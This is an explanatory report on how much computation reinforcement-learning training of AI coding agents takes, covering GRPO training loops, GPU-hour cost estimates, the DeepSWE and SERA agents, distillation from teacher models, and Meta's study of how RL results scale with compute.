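# Computation as a bottleneck in training AI coding agents

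## How a coding agent is trained and where the computation goes

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase in many steps, using tools to read and edit files and run commands and tests. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, often a bug report, and the agent looks for the cause, changes the code and checks the result. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions and memory. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annual recurring revenue of the six biggest coding assistants above $30 billion in June 2026.

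Much of a coding agent's skill comes from practice. Developers have the model attempt programming tasks, run the tests and reinforce what worked. Every attempt uses computation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a training run that generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) counts access to computing power among the constraints on model development. Whether it is the main constraint, and whether having the most computing power can keep a company ahead, depends first on where the computation goes.

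### From base model to agent

Training starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text and code. Beam's base model was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. A base model learns a great deal about programming from this data, but the data includes almost no examples of people working through a repository in a terminal, and the model is trained on code mostly in short pieces. Developers usually pretrain on sequences of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, while a whole repository or a long commit history can run to hundreds of thousands.

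Continued pretraining, which many developers call midtraining, fills some of that gap before reinforcement learning. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) published a full recipe from Nvidia in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. About 41% of the mixture was code changes and the discussions attached to them, 20% was whole repositories, 20% was the original pretraining data (so that the model would not lose what it knew) and 10% was records of agents at work. On a small model with 3 billion active parameters, training on 500 billion tokens of this mixture raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, from 60.7% to 64.5%. Most of that gain came in the first 100 billion tokens. In an earlier experiment, the mixture without the agent records gained less than one point,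 so most of the gain came from adding those records, a tenth of the data. All these scores were measured after fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the gain remains after reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate examples of good agent work. In reinforcement learning (RL), as *SERA* (2026) explains, the model learns from its own attempts, so a teacher's ability doesn't limit what it can learn. This makes RL attractive at the frontier, where no stronger teacher exists. RL also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to keep generating new attempts as it changes.

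### One training step

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) described a complete training loop in enough detail to follow in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They used 128 Nvidia H200 chips and started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, run it and train it further.

Each training step begins by drawing a set of tasks. They drew theirs from a pool of 7,249, which they had filtered from 21,336 issues in about 3,400 Python projects, removing, among others, any whose tests gave different results on repeated runs. In one task, from the chemistry library DeepChem, a function that returns the size of a dataset keeps returning the old size after the data has changed. The agent starts from the bug report. After it finishes, a test removes one of ten rows and checks that the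 function returns nine. The reference solution adds a single line of code.

For each attempt, the system starts an environment, which is an isolated copy of the codebase with its dependencies and tests. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that machines must set up, serve and reset this environment every time. The model writes a command, the environment runs it, and the output is added to the text the model reads before writing the next command. This continues until the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on turns, which Golubev and colleagues set at 40 and later at 80. One complete attempt, from the first instruction to the final state of the code, is called a rollout. Golubev and colleagues generated ten rollouts for each task, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.

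Then the tests run and each rollout gets a reward: 1 if the final code passes, 0 if it does not, less a penalty that grows once the rollout goes past ten turns. (Under the first limit, a rollout that passed but used all 40 turns ended up with nothing.)

A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, because an easy task yields it nearly every time. The usual remedy is to compare each rollout with the others on the same task. This is the idea behind group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Golubev and colleagues used in a modified form. The "advantage" of rollout *i* is

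*Aᵢ* = (*Rᵢ* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. Suppose three of ten rollouts pass, and ignore the penalty. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about +1.5 and each failure about −0.65. The update then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens it wrote in the successful rollouts become more likely in the same circumstances, and those in the failures less likely, in proportion to the advantage. The name for this kind of update is a policy gradient: the policy is the model's rule for choosing what to do next, and the gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise the expected reward. A cap keeps any one update small. In the first stage of the run, the objective gave no further credit for raising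 a token's probability by more than 30%, or for lowering it by more than 20%.

An older method, PPO, trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well a rollout is going at each point. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) worked out that GRPO, by dropping the critic, saves one forward and one backward pass over every token, plus the memory to hold the critic. But GRPO's updates are less precise, because every token in a rollout shares one advantage. If the agent wasted twenty turns on a wrong theory before finding the bug, the update reinforces the wrong theory too.

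Because advantages come from comparing the rollouts in a group, every advantage is zero if all the rollouts on a task pass or all fail. The model then learns nothing from them, although generating them takes as much computation as generating any others. Golubev and colleagues dropped such groups.

After the update, the new parameters go to the chips that generate rollouts, and the loop starts again. The original model scored 11% on SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts raised the score to about 20%, and more than 100 rounds of the loop then raised it to 39%.

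### What a run costs

The size of a run is a product of four numbers:

tokens = steps × tasks per step × rollouts per task × tokens per rollout

The computation needed for training can be estimated from the number of tokens. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains that each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Generating a token with *N* active parameters therefore takes about 2*N* FLOP. Training on that token takes about 6*N*, because the backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters, takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass (*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2025). Generating a token and training on it thus takes about 8*N* in total. Some methods also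 run a frozen copy of the model over each rollout to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the total for these methods at 10*N*.

The formula counts only active parameters because many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Beam has 501 billion parameters, but only the 23.4 billion active ones go into the formula.

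An illustrative run has 1,000 steps, each with 64 tasks, 16 rollouts per task and 100,000 tokens per rollout, on a model with 32 billion active parameters. That makes about a million rollouts and 1.0 × 10¹¹ tokens. The run uses chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100.

| Illustrative run | Generating | Training |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10¹¹ |
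| FLOP for the run | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Assumed share of peak speed | 5% | 40% |
| GPU-hours (one chip for one hour) | about 36,000 | about 14,000 |

Generation needs a third of the arithmetic but takes more than two and a half times as long. Together they take about 50,000 GPU-hours, or about eight days on 256 GPUs running without a pause. At $2 per GPU-hour, the H100 rental price that Erdil (2025) assumed in *Inference economics of language models*, a single run in which nothing goes wrong costs around $100,000.

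Some real runs are smaller than this example and others are larger. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports 10,000 steps with about three problems per step, 16 rollouts per problem and 10,000 tokens per rollout. That makes about 4.8 billion tokens, a twentieth of the example's total. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports about 16 hours on 256 H100s for one run of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent, or 4,100 GPU-hours. Its experiment needed six such runs, while the formula covers only one. Beam was much larger, at about 7 million GPU-hours over four weeks if every chip ran throughout.

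GPU time per rollout is a steadier figure. The illustrative run spends about three GPU-minutes on each rollout, and Beam's run spends about four. *RL at 1T Scale*, a technical account from Prime Intellect, a company that develops open training software, reports steps of 256 rollouts in under five minutes on 28 servers with eight H200 chips each, which is again a little over four GPU-minutes per rollout. The chips and models differ a good deal, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests the illustrative run has the right order of magnitude.

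The formula leaves out several things, and some of them are large.

One is attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the earlier ones. The computation it takes per token grows with the length of the context. The GPT-3 paper reasonably left it out because it usually made up less than 10% of the total, but coding agents have contexts many times longer. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives the missing training term as 12 × layers × width × context length. For a model with 64 layers and a width of 5,120 (illustrative values again) at 100,000 tokens, that is 3.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, twice the 6*N* in the table. Counting only the earlier tokens that each token attends to halves this term, but the total is still double 6*N*. Newer designs avoid much of this computation. In GLM-5, an open-weight model that Prime Intellect trained, each token attends to a fixed number of earlier ones,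 so the main attention step takes the same amount of computation per token however long the context gets.

The model needs the whole history of the rollout at every turn. Chips normally keep the intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache so that the model doesn't have to re-read them, and the 2*N* figure assumes that this works. Without the cache, the model would process about 2.5 million tokens in a rollout that reaches 100,000 tokens over 50 equal turns. The cache does fail in practice. *VenusRL* (2026) describes nearly full memory, a sharp drop in the share of context found in the cache, and a lot of repeated work. Updating the model can also force re-reading. *Prorsa* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the new version must re-read the entire context of every rollout still in progress. Prime Intellect keeps the old cache for those rollouts and accepts a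 mixture of versions. In the illustrative run, re-reading every rollout once in full would add about 4,500 GPU-hours at 40% of peak speed.

The last omission, by contrast, makes the example overstate the computation for rollouts. The example counts all 100,000 tokens as generated by the model, but much of a coding rollout is file contents and test logs that the model only reads. Prime Intellect saw up to four tokens read for each one generated. Reading is efficient, for reasons explained next. If four-fifths of the example's tokens came from tools and the chips read them at 40% of peak speed, rollouts would take about 11,000 GPU-hours instead of 36,000. Training would take as many GPU-hours as before because, as the accounting in *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) shows, the 6*N* applies to every token in the sequence, whether generated or read.

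So the formula alone cannot establish that generation takes longer. That takes measurement, and an account of what the chips are doing.

### Less arithmetic, more time

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. Besta and colleagues call this an irreducible dependency, because parallel hardware cannot start token 500 before token 499 exists. The chip must also fetch all the active parameters from memory again for each token, and it does a small amount of arithmetic with them each time.

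Erdil's simplest case, a short context on one chip, turns this into a formula. The time to produce one token in each of *b* simultaneous rollouts is the larger of two quantities:

time = max( *pN* / *B* , 2*Nb* / *C* )

Here *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second and *C* the number of FLOP it can perform per second. The left-hand term is the time to fetch the parameters, which is the same however many rollouts share them. The right-hand term is the time for the arithmetic, which grows with the number of rollouts. With few rollouts, fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, and the arithmetic units are idle for part of the time. The two terms are equal when *b* = *pC* / 2*B*. For Nvidia's older A100 chip, *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a ratio *C*/*B* of 142.5 FLOP per byte, so with two-byte parameters about 142 rollouts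 would have to run side by side to keep the chip busy. According to the same survey, the main operations in generation perform fewer than 8 FLOP per byte fetched. That is under 6% of what the chip could do, so 5% is a defensible figure for the example.

Running 142 rollouts at once can work for a chat service with short conversations, but it is harder with long coding rollouts because each needs its own cache. According to *WAR* (2026), the cache for a single long request can grow to tens of gigabytes. A chip may have only 80 gigabytes of memory, so fewer rollouts fit as their contexts grow. The chip must also fetch a rollout's cache for each new token in that rollout, and unlike the parameters, the cache can't be shared with other rollouts. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes slow rollouts to limited memory bandwidth, since both parameters and caches must be loaded constantly.

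Reading and training mostly avoid this problem because the tokens already exist, so the chip can fetch a set of parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between reading and generating in a rollout phase on SWE-bench tasks. Generating accounted for 3.32% of the tokens but 73.52% of the time, and reading accounted for the rest. A generated token therefore took about 80 times as long as one the model read, which suggests that the example's 5% against 40% understates the gap.

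Uneven rollout lengths cause further delays, because a system that waits for a whole batch before updating the model has to wait for the slowest rollout. *WAR* cites a finding that the longest response in a batch can be tens of times longer than the median, and Prime Intellect has seen coding rollouts last for hours. Most large systems have therefore moved to asynchronous training, in which new rollouts keep starting while the model updates. Some rollouts then come from slightly older versions of the model, and systems usually discard those that are too old. Other systems launch more rollouts than they need and keep the first to finish. In one run with a 235-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the rollouts they had started.

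*VenusRL* cites figures above 70% for the share of total time taken by rollouts, which include both generation and waiting for tools to run. Zhu and colleagues measured 81.8% with an 8-billion-parameter model, even after giving rollouts four times as many chips as training. The share is lower for other kinds of work. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, replayed the request sizes of a commercial AI service on a 32-billion-parameter model and found 49%, or 58% with longer answers. Besta and colleagues warn against treating generation as the bottleneck in every system, since good scheduling can overlap it with the other stages. For coding agents, though, the measurements suggest that generation is the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues used 192 chips for generation and 64 for training, and the training chips still spent 30%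 of the time waiting.

Those 64 also ran at only 10.5% of their peak speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a target of more than 40% for training, which the example adopts. At 10.5%, the example's training would take 52,000 hours instead of 14,000. Both columns of the table are probably optimistic for a real run.

Adding chips speeds up rollouts less than proportionally. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of rollout chips by half, from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3%. Each chip worked less efficiently because it processed fewer rollouts each time it fetched the parameters. They estimated that even with unlimited chips, and every rollout on its own set, a batch of rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the training update. Better software sometimes helps more. Lou and colleagues made rollouts run between 1.11 and 4.05 times as fast on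 the same hardware by moving chips between reading and generating as demand shifted.

### Compute bottlenecks and durable advantages

A **compute bottleneck** exists when spending money on more computation would improve results more than spending it on data, staff or methods. Slow generation and busy chips are not enough to show that a developer needs more chips. Improvement from a larger cluster is not enough either, because almost any developer would see some, even if each extra GPU-hour helped less than the one before.

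A second run by Chen and colleagues shows that training chips can sit idle even when computation is not the bottleneck. They trained GLM-5 on coding tasks with 128 chips generating rollouts and 128 training on them. The training chips spent 74% of the time waiting for rollouts. On average, however, the model solved 55% of the problems in all 16 attempts, and it learned nothing from those groups because the attempts had no differences to compare. The average reward stayed flat. More chips would have produced more perfect scores on easy problems, whereas harder problems would have let the existing chips generate useful rollouts, very likely for less money. By this definition, the run was short of suitable tasks. Idle hardware is weak evidence for or against a computation bottleneck. Better evidence comes from cases where computation changed and little else did, or where a developer with fewer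 chips matched one with more.

A **durable advantage** is a lead that rivals cannot close within about a year by copying, renting capacity or improving their methods. Copying includes distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Renting is easier for RL than for pretraining, at least in principle, because rollouts and updates can happen in different places, as Patel and AJ point out. They knew of at least one laboratory that used idle capacity in the clusters serving its customers. The scheduling result suggests that better methods can substitute for hardware, but a method that everyone can download also helps the company with the most hardware.

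The cause of a lead matters as much as its length. Patel and AJ also argue that the real source of lasting advantage is data, especially the records a company collects from people using its product. A developer with such records and the largest cluster might stay ahead for years because of the records rather than the cluster. A chip shortage can also hold a developer back badly without giving its better-supplied rival a lasting advantage, if the developer can rent the missing capacity.

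## DeepSWE and SERA: two small open agents and what they cost

Training a working coding agent can cost as little as a few thousand dollars if other developers have already paid for the models it builds on. DeepSWE and SERA-32B are useful examples because their developers published their methods and budgets. Both agents started as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. DeepSWE learned from its own attempts through reinforcement learning, while SERA-32B learned by imitating a larger model, and this took about a tenth as much computation.

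### DeepSWE: reinforcement learning alone

Agentica, a team that develops open training software, released DeepSWE in July 2025 with the cloud company Together AI. The 4,500 training tasks came from R2E-Gym, a public collection of coding environments. The developers excluded tasks from any project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified (Together AI, *DeepSWE*, 2025). Each training step used 64 tasks with eight rollouts per task. The agent earned a reward only if its final code passed a selection of tests within five minutes. Training for about 200 steps took six days on 64 H100s and raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent solved in one attempt from 23% to 42.2%.

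The run therefore used about 9,200 GPU-hours, or $18,400 at $2 per GPU-hour, for roughly 102,000 rollouts. Including the training update, each rollout took 5.4 GPU-minutes, a little more than Beam's four.

The context length in training is less certain. The documentation of rLLM, Agentica's training software, lists a maximum of 65,536 tokens, but a comment beside the launch command in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* gives 16,000. The limit in the final evaluation was 64,000 tokens and 100 steps. Going beyond 32,000 tokens in evaluation added at most two points to the score.

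The developers excluded from the update every rollout that ran out of context, steps or time. An agent sometimes passes the tests by luck and then goes on editing files at random, and rewarding that behaviour can make training collapse. Golubev and colleagues are wary of excluding such rollouts, because in their run the overlong ones often came from an agent stuck in a loop, and a model that is never penalised for looping may loop more. The excluded rollouts are among the longest, so they use a lot of computation without contributing to the update.

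The 9,200 GPU-hours also exclude failed experiments. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude models, and none improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other task collections also produced little improvement, often because every rollout on a task failed. Like Chen and colleagues' GLM-5 run, those experiments probably lacked enough suitable tasks.

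### A larger model and a longer context

Golubev and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter agent in 2025 on a larger scale than DeepSWE in almost every respect, but it scored three points lower on SWE-bench Verified. They trained it in two stages. The first used 300 tasks per iteration and contexts of up to 65,000 tokens, and the agent reached 35.7%. The second used 100 harder tasks per iteration and doubled the context to 131,000 tokens, which raised the score to 39.0%.

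The second stage may have helped less than those figures suggest. On two sets of newer tasks excluded from the training data, the score went from 36.5% to 35.0% on one and from 31.2% to 31.7% on the other. Both changes are within the margin of error.

With ten rollouts per task and more than 100 iterations, the run generated at least 100,000 rollouts and perhaps 300,000. If GPU time per rollout grows in proportion to model size, they took between 20,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours. This is a rough guess because it ignores the longer contexts and the newer chips.

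Much of the difference from DeepSWE came from the starting model. Qwen3-32B started at 23%, compared with 11% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which often wrote commands in the wrong format. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows the smaller, newer base model ahead of the older one on 10 of 15 general benchmarks. DeepSWE's developers got that improvement free, and it probably helped them more than a larger cluster would have.

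### Choosing among several attempts

DeepSWE's best-known score, 59.0%, comes from making 16 attempts at each task and submitting one. Users don't have hidden tests to show which attempt is right, so Together AI combined two other ways to choose. One model, trained on correct and incorrect solutions, scores each attempt. Another writes new tests, and the system favours the attempt that passes the most. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 71% of the tasks, which is the highest score that better selection could have reached. With eight attempts per task, the score was 57.9%.

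This shifts computation from training, which happens once, to the extra attempts made on every task. If an attempt takes four GPU-minutes, fifteen extra attempts add one GPU-hour per task. After about 9,200 tasks, they have used as much computation as the whole training run, not counting the computation needed to choose among the attempts. This works well for a small company with a few hundred bugs a year, but poorly for a product that handles millions of requests.

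Reinforcement learning shifts computing costs from use to training. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model of Golubev and colleagues solved 20.5% of the tasks in one attempt and 43.0% in at least one of ten attempts. Afterwards, it solved 39.0% in one attempt, achieving most of the gain that ten attempts and a perfect selector would have provided. Such training is worth more to developers with more customers, so large companies have a reason to spend on it that research groups don't.

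### SERA: learning from a teacher

Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released SERA-32B in January 2026. Dettmers (2026), one of its developers, describes how a shortage of hardware and staff shaped the method. The team had 32 GPUs. It first planned to insert bugs into working code, have a strong model fix them, and then run tests to confirm each fix. It didn't have the resources for the testing infrastructure, so it tried skipping the tests.

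The resulting method uses a teacher, usually GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai. It has four steps:

1. The software picks a random function in a working codebase and tells the teacher that there is a bug related to it, choosing from 51 types of bug. Usually no such bug exists. The teacher looks around anyway and finds something to improve, such as a missing check or a confusing piece of structure.
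2. The teacher writes a description of its change, in the style of a request that a programmer might submit to the project.
3. The teacher starts again from the original code and tries to make the same change with only the description to go on.
4. The software compares the two sets of edits, *P*₁ and *P*₂, by calculating *r* = |*P*₂ ∩ *P*₁| / |*P*₁|, the share of the lines in the first that reappear in the second.

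The student then trains on the teacher's attempts. The original plan was to keep only attempts with a high *r*. But *SERA* reports that students trained on up to 7,400 attempts scored about the same whether those attempts had to match perfectly or didn't have to match at all. The final SERA-32B trained on 25,224 second attempts with no minimum overlap.

The developers think wrong answers can teach as well as right ones because a student model at this level mostly learns the routine of the job, such as finding the relevant file and turning an intention into an edit, and failed attempts show that routine too. They expect correctness to matter more once the student has mastered the routine. The evidence that wrong answers teach equally well is also limited, because the difference was close to statistically significant (*p* = 0.066) with only a few training runs per threshold.

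The teacher's written reasoning mattered far more. When the team removed it from 4,200 demonstrations and left only the commands, the student scored 23.0% instead of 41.0%. The student, Qwen3-32B, scores 24.4% with no extra training, so training on the commands alone gave no measurable improvement. This may explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a worse teacher than GLM-4.5-Air despite a similar benchmark score. With nearly 5,000 demonstrations from each, Claude's student reached 30.0% and GLM's reached 38.5%. Companies with closed models often hide the full reasoning, which makes those models harder to distil.

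### What the money bought

Three prices for SERA have circulated, each for a different result.

The first is about $2,000, for 40 GPU-days (960 GPU-hours). *SERA* gives this as the cost of matching DeepSWE, including demonstrations and training. The true figure may be lower, since 7,400 demonstrations at a total cost of $1,382 already gave 44.0%, with half the context that DeepSWE had in its evaluation. Ai2's *Open Coding Agents* (2026) gives the 40 GPU-days for the finished SERA-32B instead, which is harder to reconcile with the published prices. SERA-32B's 25,224 demonstrations came from a larger teacher model, GLM-4.6, at about 17 cents each, so they would have cost about $4,300. Adding the first attempts, which SERA-32B did not train on, brings the total to about $7,200.

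The second price, $9,000, is for matching Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight coding model from the French company Mistral. It is an extrapolation. The developers fitted a curve to their results,

*score* = *c* − *a* × *cost*^(−*b*)

where *c* is the score that unlimited spending would approach, about 70%. Their largest experiment on this curve cost $2,987 and scored 46.6%, while the target was 50.0%. Small differences in the assumptions move the answer a long way. An appendix gives $7,000 or $15,000, depending on whether the developer pays Z.ai to run the teacher or runs it on rented chips, and Ai2 gives $12,000. The published results imply a *b* of about 0.12, so doubling the budget closes only 8% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, or about two points at this level.

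With a context of 32,000 tokens, the finished SERA-32B scored 49.5%, matching Devstral within the margin of error. Devstral was ahead at 64,000 tokens, with 59.1% to SERA-32B's 54.2%, and it reaches 68.0% with 256,000.

The third price, $1,300, is for a model specialized in a single project. The team generated 8,000 demonstrations from the project and trained a student on them. The student solved 52.2% of tasks from the web framework Django, and its teacher solved 51.2%. Students trained on general coding data did not reach that level even with twice as many demonstrations. This is probably the most useful of the three results for a company with a large private codebase, but the team could test it only on public projects, which were probably in Qwen3's original training data.

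### Why imitation costs less

An attempt takes about the same amount of computation under either method. *SERA* puts the teacher's computation at 0.065 GPU-hours per demonstration, and training on each demonstration adds about 0.028.

| | DeepSWE | SERA, 40 GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the attempts | the agent itself | the teacher |
| Attempts | about 102,000 | about 10,000 |
| GPU-minutes per attempt, with training | 5.4 | 5.6 |
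| GPU-hours | about 9,200 | 960 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $18,400 | $1,920 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from needing a tenth as many attempts, and the main reason is how much the model learns from each. In imitation, training adjusts the student to reduce

*loss* = −(1/*T*) × Σ log π(*yₜ* | everything before *yₜ*)

where *y*₁ to *y_T* are the tokens the teacher wrote and π is the probability that the student gives to each of them. Every one of those tokens is a separate correction. The student learns which file the teacher opened, which line it changed and how it explained the choice. (Output from tools doesn't count. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), a later project that also trained agents by imitation, leaves it out of the loss so that the student learns to act and not to predict test logs.) By *SERA*'s estimate, a typical demonstration contains about 7,700 tokens written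 by the teacher. A DeepSWE rollout of any length produces a single pass or fail.

Failed attempts add to the cost of reinforcement learning. At the start of training, DeepSWE failed more than three-quarters of the time. Collecting successful attempts from a weak model for fine-tuning is also wasteful. Golubev and colleagues generated about 72,000 attempts and kept 6,548. By contrast, the Ai2 team rejected about 2% of its teacher model's first attempts.

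Demonstrations can also be reused, whereas rollouts go out of date as the model changes. SERA's student models were trained on the same demonstrations three times. Ai2 has published more than 200,000 demonstrations, so other developers can skip the generation step, which accounts for 70% of the cost.

The same pattern appears outside coding agents. Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, including reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into the smaller ones. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, distillation gave the small models better scores than four-stage training did, for a tenth of the GPU-hours. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a small model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to above 41% within 150 updates when it learned from a teacher, and to about 25% with GRPO.

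### Who paid for the teacher

Those teachers were also trained with reinforcement learning, and the student's budget does not include that training. The same is true of SERA. Z.ai paid to develop its teachers, GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6, and then released them for anyone to use. If Ai2 had needed to train its own teacher first, the $2,000 would have been a negligible part of the total cost.

DeepSWE was trained without a teacher model, but it started from Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had already pretrained and taught to reason. "Reinforcement learning alone" therefore describes only the last and least compute-intensive part of the work. Pretraining a model of that size on as much text as Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would take about 3 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, more than 300 times as many as DeepSWE's run used.

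The headline figure also excludes the compute used for research. Dettmers says the team tried and abandoned two earlier methods, and moved from 32 GPUs to 96 once the results looked promising. Running 32 GPUs for one month would use 23,000 GPU-hours, 24 times the headline figure. A developer who copies the finished recipe also avoids most of this compute.

This is discouraging for a company hoping to keep a lead. SERA used a tenth of the computation to catch up with DeepSWE in under seven months, well short of the year a lead must last to count as durable. But SERA could do this because a better model was available to copy, and distillation can take a follower past the leader only if a student model can become better than its teacher.

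### Can a student pass its teacher?

It seems that a student model can sometimes beat its teacher, but not by much. The Django result is the best evidence of this from coding agents. A sensible explanation is that the student has practised on the project, while the teacher has to read the code afresh each time. The student also beat the teacher on the mathematics library SymPy, by 51.1% to 48.9%, but lost by six points on Sphinx, a documentation tool.

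The two wins are fragile. The team tried several ways of filtering the demonstrations and reported the one that scored best on each project. With no filter, the student scored below its teacher on Django and SymPy. It also scored below its teacher on all three projects when both had 64,000 tokens of context, by two points on Django, eight on SymPy and 13 on Sphinx. *SERA* lists the claim that a student matched its teacher among its low-confidence findings.

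General coding skill shows a clearer limit. The student of GLM-4.5-Air levelled off at 46.6%, four points below its teacher. GLM-4.6 scores ten points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, but its student scored only three points higher than the first student and 11 points below GLM-4.6 itself. The developers concluded that, beyond a certain point, finding a stronger teacher is more efficient than generating more demonstrations.

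A student model can beat its teacher by a larger margin on a narrow task. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its 8-billion-parameter teacher on one type of logic puzzle. Such puzzles are much more uniform than software projects, so this result is only weak evidence about whether an imitator could overtake the best coding agent in general.

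### The distance to the best agents

*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that by mid-2026 the best models were solving nearly 100% of SWE-bench and its variants, and that some of the problems may have leaked into the models' training data. DeepSWE's 42.2% and SERA-32B's 54.2% are far lower, even after a generous allowance for leaks. Dettmers accepts that a 32-billion-parameter model does not perform at the frontier.

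The real gap is probably larger, because the leading agents have moved on to harder tasks. One newer benchmark, from the company Datacurve, is also called DeepSWE but is unrelated to Agentica's model. The research organisation Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks from 91 open-source projects. By Datacurve's count, the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, compared with 120 in SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier and already demanding test. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, from September 2026, gives an agent up to 20 hours for each task. One task is to rewrite the version-control program git in another programming language.

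SERA-32B trained on contexts of 32,000 tokens, and work of that length would take many times more. It also learned habits from its demonstrations that don't carry over to other settings. When its developers connected it to Claude Code, it would finish an edit and then try to call a "submit" tool that did not exist there.

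## Meta's 400,000 GPU-hour study of how results grow with computation

A leading developer has no stronger teacher to imitate, so it must rely on reinforcement learning and judge in advance how much a larger run will improve results. The most thorough public evidence comes from mathematics. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), many of them at Meta, studied how results grow as training continues. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, over forty times as many as DeepSWE's run.

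Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a collection of about 53,000 maths problems whose answers software can check. In each attempt, the model wrote its reasoning and answer in a single response of at most about 14,000 tokens. Each update used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 problems. Every 100 updates, the researchers measured the pass rate (the average share of correct attempts) on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

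### A curve with a ceiling

The pass rate rose along a curve that flattens towards a limit:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*C* is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours, and *R*(*C*) is the pass rate at that point. *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling it would approach with unlimited computation. *C*mid is the computation at which the pass rate is halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs.

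For illustration, a model with *B* = 1 and *C*mid = 2,000 GPU-hours that starts at a pass rate of 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60 would reach 0.45 after 2,000 GPU-hours, 0.54 after 8,000 and 0.58 after 32,000. The 6,000 GPU-hours after the first 2,000 add nine percentage points, while the next 24,000 add only four. With *B* = 2, the model would reach 0.58 after 8,000 GPU-hours. Well past *C*mid, each doubling of computation halves the remaining distance to the ceiling when *B* is 1, and cuts it to about a quarter when *B* is 2.

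In the longest run, the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and used it to forecast the rest, and the later measurements followed the forecast closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data, predicting a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean solving every problem every time. The run levelled off near 0.65.

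Still, the forecast was easier than the size of the run suggests. By the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most three percentage points. A run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger model with 17 billion active parameters, was a slightly harder test. The team forecast from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, and the results again followed the curve.

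These forecasts extended to two to three times the computation already used. That is enough to decide halfway through a run whether to continue, or to compare two methods at 8,000 GPU-hours before running either for 16,000. A run of DeepSWE's size would be weak evidence of how a run a hundred times larger would perform.

### Raising the ceiling or reaching it sooner

One method can improve faster than another and still level off at lower performance, so early results are a poor guide to which one to scale up. Raising *A* increases the best performance a run can reach, while raising *B* or lowering *C*mid only reduces the computation needed to approach it.

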